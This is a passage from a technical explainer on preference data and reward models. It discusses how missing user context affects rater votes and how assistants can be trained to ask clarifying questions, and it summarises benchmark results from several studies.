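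Too much context can also reduce accuracy. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models and model judges invented user profiles with about 200 statements about values and four about style. The best accuracy was just under 75% with the full profile and over 99% with only the relevant statements. The higher figure is partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when it saw just the relevant statements. The drop is still informative, because the full profiles contained those same statements.

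A short note naming the sport will probably work better for the football prompt than a long biography that mentions the user's home town.

### Guessed context and real votes

Chatbot Arena data better shows how the method works on real preferences. Its users vote on responses to their own prompts, so they know what the prompts meant. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 write a likely criterion for each of 1,000 of these votes. In one version, they gave GPT-4 only the prompt and both responses; in the other, they also included the vote.

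| Model | No context | Context guessed without the vote | Context written with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 0.771 | 0.787 | 0.858 |
| Mistral RM, 7B | 0.776 | 0.793 | 0.859 |
| Context-aware model, 7B | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.909 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 0.778 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.720 | 0.771 | 0.858 |

Adding guessed context raised the trained model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, a net gain of nine votes in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Even this small gain may not come from a better understanding of the user, because GPT-4 first chose the winning response and then wrote a criterion that would lead another judge to the same choice. The criterion therefore passed on GPT-4's choice as well as its guess about the context.

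The jump to 0.909 shows that the model can follow a useful criterion, but the criterion leaks the answer. If someone votes for "60 minutes", GPT-4 can write "gives the playing time of an American football game", which makes the right choice obvious. Even if a user accidentally clicked on the worse of two poems, GPT-4 could write a criterion that favors it by finding some quality it has more of. The 13.7-point gain therefore doesn't measure how much of the disagreement comes from missing context.

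A control would be to reverse a random half of the votes before GPT-4 writes the criteria. If the trained model then matches the reversed votes nearly as often as the real ones, most of the gain comes from the leak. Something the user wrote before seeing the responses is a better source of context.

Pitis and colleagues also added context to RewardBench, and the trained model's accuracy rose from 0.838 to 0.871. They wrote one context for each of the benchmark's categories. In a category called "should refuse", the context called for a refusal. Such a context resembles a developer's standing instructions for a known use, but it also gives the model a strong hint about which response is correct.

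### Learning the context from earlier votes

A user's votes on other prompts can supply context without revealing the vote the model has to predict. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write five user profiles and label RPR pairs as each user would. GPT-4 then tried to reconstruct each profile from that user's votes on separate prompts. The context-aware model's average accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two votes, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the original profile.

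That is a large gain from 32 votes, but GPT-4 wrote the profiles, produced the votes and reconstructed the profiles. Real people may be less consistent. The profiles also describe general tastes, such as a liking for stories or practical advice, which won't reveal which sport someone means.

Other methods skip the written profile and give the reward model the user's earlier votes directly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested such models by swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those votes, which reverses the user's apparent preferences. The models still made the same prediction in 85.95% of the cases they had got right before the swap.

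The examples did affect the models: including them raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the questions a user had asked, and made little use of which response the user chose. Their method uses each earlier vote to make a small, temporary change to the reward model's weights, and it beat existing methods by up to 5.85 percentage points.

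When a prompt is ambiguous, a person's earlier questions may be legitimate evidence of what they mean. Someone who has asked about the Super Bowl is more likely to mean American football when they say "football", whichever answers they chose. Relying on the questions and ignoring the choices is more harmful when the missing context is a person's taste, because two people can ask the same questions and like different answers.

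Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simple one-layer transformer can remain wrong about a new person's preferences even after seeing unlimited votes. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on the votes would eventually recover those preferences, so the limit comes from the model rather than the votes. Sun and colleagues avoid this limit by adding response times, which indicate how strong a preference is. Like the mouse traces described earlier, response times wouldn't show which reading of the prompt a person had in mind.

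*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also uses example votes that share a criterion, but its model predicts a distribution over the probability that one response wins. In principle, that distribution could stay wide when the examples don't determine which response should win.

### Inferring intent during training

Labeling the context of every pair is expensive. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cost by training several scoring functions on ordinary votes with no context. A small network called a router then learns how much weight to give each function in a given context. The router needs only 50 labeled examples for each criterion, or 450 for the nine criteria tested on RPR.

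When trained on RPR, this method reached 82.2% accuracy on it, compared with 65.9% for a single scoring function. When both were trained on a large general collection of preferences instead, they reached 81.1% and 80.0%, so the advantage depends heavily on the training data.

A router also can't supply information missing from its input. Suppose one scoring function always favors the soccer answer and another always favors the American football answer. With only the prompt, the best the router can do is weight them 60% and 40%. It then predicts that A wins 60% of the time, just as a Bradley-Terry model does.

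Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, try to infer the intent from the prompt itself. Their method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A classifier predicts the user's intent, and the assistant takes that prediction into account when it answers. Training also adds a bonus to the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses:

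λ × (similarity of the chosen response to the intent − similarity of the rejected response to the intent)

The constant λ sets the size of the bonus. If the chosen response is closer to the inferred intent, the gap grows.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answer to a reference answer, on a test about cultural and community preferences. GDPO is an earlier method that predicts the beliefs of different groups.

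| Training method | GPT2-Large | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.6% | 31.9% |
| GDPO | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| A-IPO | 68.1% | 41.6% |
| A-IPO with one average intent for every prompt | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| A-IPO without the similarity bonus | 62.1% | 40.2% |

Replacing the inferred intents with an average one removed A-IPO's whole gain over DPO on GPT2-Large, which is good evidence that the inference helped. On Pythia, most of the gain remained, so something else in the method must account for what remained. With 731 test prompts, A-IPO's 2.7-point lead over GDPO on Pythia could easily be chance.

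Both models were small and old even in 2025, and GPT-4 wrote the response pairs and judged the answers. Intents were also unusually easy to infer from the data. The templates called for background clues in each prompt, which the football prompt lacks, and the classifier predicted the correct intent about 92% of the time across 231 categories.

A larger score gap isn't always better either. On the football pair, a gap of 0.41 matches the 60% vote for A. If the classifier classifies the prompt as being about soccer and the bonus adds 0.2 to the gap, the predicted chance of A winning rises to about 65%, even though the prompt is just as ambiguous.

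*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) likewise rewards responses that match an intention derived from the prompt alone. Two users who type the same words are therefore assigned the same intention, even if they mean different sports.

### Who should choose the context?

The user is the best source of the missing context, since only the user knows what the prompt meant. But people don't always know what they want in an unfamiliar situation. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a language model help users clarify their preferences through dialogue, then turn those preferences into a reward function. That could suit someone planning a long project, but it would be excessive for a question about football.

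A developer can reasonably set the context when an assistant has a narrow purpose. On an English soccer club's website, for example, "football" clearly means soccer. A general-purpose assistant has no such context, but leaving the context blank doesn't make the judgment neutral, because the reward model may have learned defaults of its own. Ghate and colleagues found that reward models without a user profile leaned towards secular values and towards long, confident answers.

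Raters can suggest possible contexts, and Pitis and colleagues propose spending some of the annotation budget on collecting these suggestions. A team could then train a model to predict how likely each context is. But these probabilities should reflect the people who will use the assistant, who may differ from the raters.

Inferring a context from personal details is riskier. In one example from Wang and colleagues' study, the prompt is a question about which drink most likely caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease, and the method is supposed to infer a cultural context from it. The name presumably suggests that he doesn't drink alcohol. That could be wrong, and the mistake could matter in a medical answer. The researchers warn that inaccurate inferences can reinforce stereotypes.

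When nobody has supplied a context, the assistant doesn't always have to pick one. With the earlier values for the football answers, C is worth 8 to everyone, while A ("90 minutes") is worth 10 to users who mean soccer and nothing to the rest. A is therefore better on average only if more than 80% of users mean soccer. The model in the worked example estimated 80% when the true figure was 60%. With that estimate, A and C appear equally good, although C is better by two points. A team can use this kind of calculation to decide how accurate its context probabilities need to be.

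A preference dataset should record who supplied each context and when. When a team tests how well a reward model predicts preferences, it can then exclude any context whose writer already knew the vote.

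## Rating responses after a follow-up turn

If a user asks how long a football game lasts, a rater may have to compare "90 minutes" with "Which kind of football do you mean?" The clarifying question may lead to a better answer, but the rater never sees that answer. A team can fix this by letting raters reply to the question and then judge the final answer. In tests with simulated users, models trained on such judgments asked more useful questions. Deciding when to ask has proved harder, and a method from 2026 still asks many unnecessary questions.

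### Do raters penalise clarifying questions?

In May 2024, Zhang, Knox and Choi asked three assistants "Who is the highest paid football player?" GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet named soccer players, Gemini named an American football quarterback, and none asked which sport the user meant. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), they speculate that assistants often guess like this because raters prefer a complete but presumptuous answer to a clarifying question that leaves the request unanswered, so training on those preferences discourages asking. They didn't test this explanation on raters.

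*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. They looked for what distinguishes winning from losing responses in seven preference datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two responses into a few recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

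In HH-RLHF, one of these features was giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions. It appeared in 24% of pairs and raised the win rate by 7 percentage points. By the researchers' definition, a direct response would therefore beat an equally long clarifying one about 53.5% of the time. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered the win rate by 14 points. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these votes may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether, even if the raters only wanted an answer where one was possible.

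The 7-point disadvantage fits the speculation but supports it only weakly. It is a correlation, and the features come from the responses alone, so the method can't distinguish questions that the prompt called for from questions that wasted the user's time. The researchers also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, which would probably have excluded the football prompt. The features also predict HH-RLHF's votes rather poorly, with an AUROC of 0.587 against 0.789 for a trained reward model. But holding length constant may understate the disadvantage, since questions tend to be short and raters often favor longer responses.

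The pattern may not hold everywhere. On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer gained 8 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values and everyday advice, making the answer depend on the user's circumstances changed the win rate by only 1 point.

A direct test would show two groups of raters the same pairs of responses to ambiguous prompts. One group would vote at once, and the other would vote after replying to the clarifying question and reading the final answer. If questions won more often in the second group, the difference would be due to the first group seeing only a single turn. Neither team ran that comparison. *Feedback by Design* (2026) still describes training as relying mostly on judgments of single turns, such as a thumbs up or a comparison of two whole responses. It suggests searching usage logs for users who flag the same error repeatedly, since the assistant might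 have done better to ask.

### Voting on the outcome

Zhang, Knox and Choi call their alternative double-turn preferences. It works as follows:

1. Each rater reads the prompt and several responses, some of which answer directly and some of which ask a question.
2. The rater replies to each question according to their own reading of the prompt.
3. The model uses the reply to write a final answer for that rater.
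4. The rater marks whether each direct answer, and each final answer, gave them what they wanted.
5. The team ranks the responses by the share of raters they satisfied. If a direct answer ties with a question, the direct answer wins.

For the football prompt, let Response Q be "Which kind of football do you mean?" and suppose that the model uses every reply correctly.

| Response | Satisfied, of six thinking of soccer | Satisfied, of four thinking of American football | Share satisfied |
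|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90 minutes | 6 | 0 | 60% |
| B: 60 minutes | 0 | 4 | 40% |
| C: both times | 6 | 4 | 100% |
| Q: which kind? | 6 | 4 | 100% |

Both C and Q now rank above A, whereas a Bradley-Terry model trained on ordinary comparisons of A, B and C puts A first. The tie rule places C ahead of Q, which seems right, because C gives everyone an answer without another turn. Q is more valuable when a response can't cover every reading briefly, as with a request for a long essay. A clarifying question doesn't help if it fails to distinguish between the readings. If the model asks "Would you like the answer in minutes or hours?" and then assumes soccer, it satisfies the same number of raters as A, six, and the tie rule places it below A.

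Counting satisfied raters before breaking ties keeps individual raters' tie-breaks from deciding the winner. Suppose each rater instead picked a favorite between A and Q, breaking ties towards the direct answer. The six soccer raters would choose A, because both responses satisfied them, and A would win by six votes to four.

The tie rule does little to prevent needless questions. If 99 raters in 100 think of soccer, Q still beats A by 100 to 99, and everyone has to answer a question for the sake of one person. Subtracting points for the user's effort in answering would help. In the earlier example, a suitable direct answer is worth 10 points and an unsuitable one nothing. With a 1-point penalty, Q is worth 9 and beats A only when fewer than 90% of users mean soccer. C is worth 8, so Q beats it if the penalty is less than 2 points.

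The ranking also depends on the model that writes the final answer. If that model properly uses only half the replies, Q satisfies five raters and drops below A. A team that improves its model may therefore need to collect these votes again.

### A test with simulated users

Zhang, Knox and Choi tested the idea without human raters. They used AmbigQA, a set of real search queries for which annotators had listed the answers to different readings. For each listed answer, they simulated a user who wanted that answer. The test set had 1,960 queries, and the 1,172 ambiguous ones had 3.7 answers on average.

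The researchers taught three base models to ask questions, using examples written by GPT-4. Each model then wrote six candidate questions per query. The researchers ranked these in different ways and trained the model on the rankings with DPO. One ranking came from Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. Another ordered the questions by the share of simulated users who ended up with their own answer.

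During testing, GPT-4 simulated the users. It received the answer the user wanted and had to reply to the clarifying question without stating that answer. If it found no suitable reply, or if the reply contained the answer, the attempt counted as a failure.

The table gives the answer F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the listed answers that the model gives. A single correct answer to a query with two listed answers scores 67%, because it covers only half of them. To make the comparison fairer, one version of direct answering could give as many answers as there were users. Models that asked a question first were scored more strictly, since each answer had to suit the user who received it.

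| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, one answer | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Direct, several sampled answers | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always asks, before ranking | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by Starling | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, trained on outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

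Ranking by outcome scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than ranking by Starling and more than 11 points higher than direct answering. Starling's rankings gave no consistent benefit and slightly lowered the score with Llama 3.

This is good evidence that outcomes help to pick the better of two questions. It provides little evidence about whether human raters undervalue questions, because Starling's preferences came from AI feedback and, in these runs, it ranked questions only against other questions, not against answers.

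Ranking by outcome beat Starling by about 7 points on unambiguous queries, but by only 2.5 to 5 points on ambiguous ones. This is surprising because unambiguous queries had just one listed answer, so a clarifying question had no competing answers to separate. The researchers conclude that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general. A less encouraging explanation is that the simulated user knew the answer and could hint at it without stating it. A real user who asks who sang a song usually can't offer clues about the singer.

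In most of these runs, a separate model wrote the final answer. When the researchers merged the two models into one, F1 fell to between 28.7 and 34.6, still slightly above the results with Starling's rankings.

### Deciding whether to ask

The model in the last row of the table is closer to what a developer needs, because it could either ask or answer. It asked on 56% to 61% of queries and scored 3 to 4 points higher than direct answering, but 7 to 9 points lower than the model that always asked.

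It was also poor at recognising ambiguity. The Llama 2 version's choice to ask or answer matched the human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. A separate classifier, trained to predict when to ask, reached 59.0%, but using its decisions lowered F1 from 24.3 to 23.9. More accurate decisions may not raise F1, because asking about an ambiguous query doesn't help if the model can't use the reply. Random decisions gave an F1 of 23.4, so learning when to ask added less than one point.

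The labels may be part of the problem. AmbigQA marks a query about the date of the first Soviet atomic test as ambiguous and lists both "29 August 1949" and "7:00 a.m." as answers, but few people would want an assistant to ask whether they meant the day or the time.

Simulating one user per listed answer also gives every reading equal weight. The football prompt would have one soccer user and one American football user, whatever the real proportions, which overstates the value of questions about rare readings. Someone also has to list the possible answers beforehand. Human raters would bring their own readings, but a small group can miss the rarer ones.

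Human voting would be slow, too. With four raters and six candidate questions, each prompt needs 24 replies and 24 final answers for people to read. The experiment covered only one follow-up turn and short factual answers, which a program can check for an exact match. It therefore left out responses like C and tasks such as essays, where the user may need several exchanges.

### Rewarding the decision as well as the answer

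An outcome reward can only reinforce questions that a model sometimes asks. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, ran into this with Qwen2.5-7B, which never asked anything after its initial supervised training. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that has three parts:

- **Answer quality:** how closely the final answer's words match the correct answer.
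- **Credit for each question:** how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer.
- **Ambiguity bonus:** plus 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and minus 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear query directly earns no bonus.

The credit for a question is 0.3 times the change in the logarithm of that probability, within set limits. If the reply "soccer" raises the probability of "90 minutes" from 50% to 95%, the credit is 0.3 × ln(0.95/0.50), or 0.19. A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" earns little if the reply just repeats the request.

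The table shows results on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing the user. In a typical ambiguous query, the amount requested could be for either of two years.

| Reward used in training | Answer F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With credit for each question | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
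| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Rewarding only the answer led the model to ask very few questions. The bonus was the main reason it asked more, and the credit made its questions more useful. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Only about 16% of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous. In 100 queries, the full method would ask clarifying questions on roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and, at its 26% rate, 22 of the 84 clear ones. Around three-fifths of its questions would therefore be unnecessary by the dataset's labels.

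On unfamiliar search queries from NQ Open, the same model asked a clarifying question only 9.4% of the time. Li, Wu and Meng see this restraint as a good result, but the model may have asked too rarely, since AmbigQA's annotators marked about 56% of their queries from the same source as ambiguous. The method also needs ambiguity labels for training and users who reply accurately.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, instead score clarifying questions against a checklist of details they removed from a complete question. Before the last turn, a clarifying question scores 1.0 if it covers every missing detail, 0.8 if it covers some and −0.8 if it covers none, while answering too early scores −2.0. On the last turn, a correct answer scores 1.0, a wrong answer scores −1.0 and another clarifying question scores −2.0.

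"Which kind of football do you mean?" would earn the full 1.0, and "Can you tell me more?" would lose 0.8. But every training prompt is missing something or contains a false claim, so this reward gives a model little chance to learn that a clear prompt needs no question. The accompanying benchmark does record how often a model keeps asking after it has resolved everything on the checklist.

### What an unnecessary question costs

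*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole conversation. A model earns 1 point for identifying what the user meant, with deductions for the text it generates and for unhelpful behavior, such as asking about something irrelevant or continuing after the meaning is clear. The model can ask up to five questions. The table shows four models' results on factual queries with a cooperative simulated user.

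| Model | Identified the meaning | Questions asked | Overall reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identified what the user meant about equally often, but Scout generated nearly twice as many questions and scored a third lower. K2-Think's score is harder to interpret. Its text penalty alone was 4.58, more than four times the value of a correct result. K2-Think is a reasoning model, so much of that penalty may come from reasoning that a user would never read. The score also leaves out the user's effort in replying. It therefore reflects the developer's computing costs at least as much as the user's annoyance.

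Models that ask questions earn less reward when users are less helpful. When the simulated user gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.0 questions instead of 1.1, and its reward fell from 0.57 to 0.43. Its reward was 0.40 when the user contradicted themselves. Llama 4 Maverick identified the user's meaning about 77% of the time with all three kinds of user, but its reward fell from 0.56 to 0.49 because the conversations grew longer.

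### A trial with real users

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested an outcome-trained model with people. The task was to describe an image for an image generator. For training, they hid 1 to 15 details from each detailed description and let Qwen3-8B ask a simulated user one question per hidden detail. They rewarded the model according to the share of hidden details its final description included.

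With simulated users, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the models couldn't ask questions, it was 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from the questions and not from better guessing. But when the trained model could choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered less.

Seventy-six people then completed 456 rounds in a preregistered study. Each participant saw a target image, wrote a prompt for it and answered questions until they wanted to stop.

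| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the target, description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity to the target, image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People got closer to the target with fewer questions and in 18% less time, but they read and wrote more words, so counting questions alone would overstate the saving. Training against impatient simulated users had no clear benefit, even in tests with other impatient simulated users.

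This is encouraging evidence that training with simulated users can carry over to people. However, Pranav M R and colleagues measured similarity with an embedding model rather than asking participants to vote on the results. Participants could look at the target throughout, so they always knew what they wanted. Because they also decided when the questions stopped, the study didn't test whether the model could recognise a request that needed no question.
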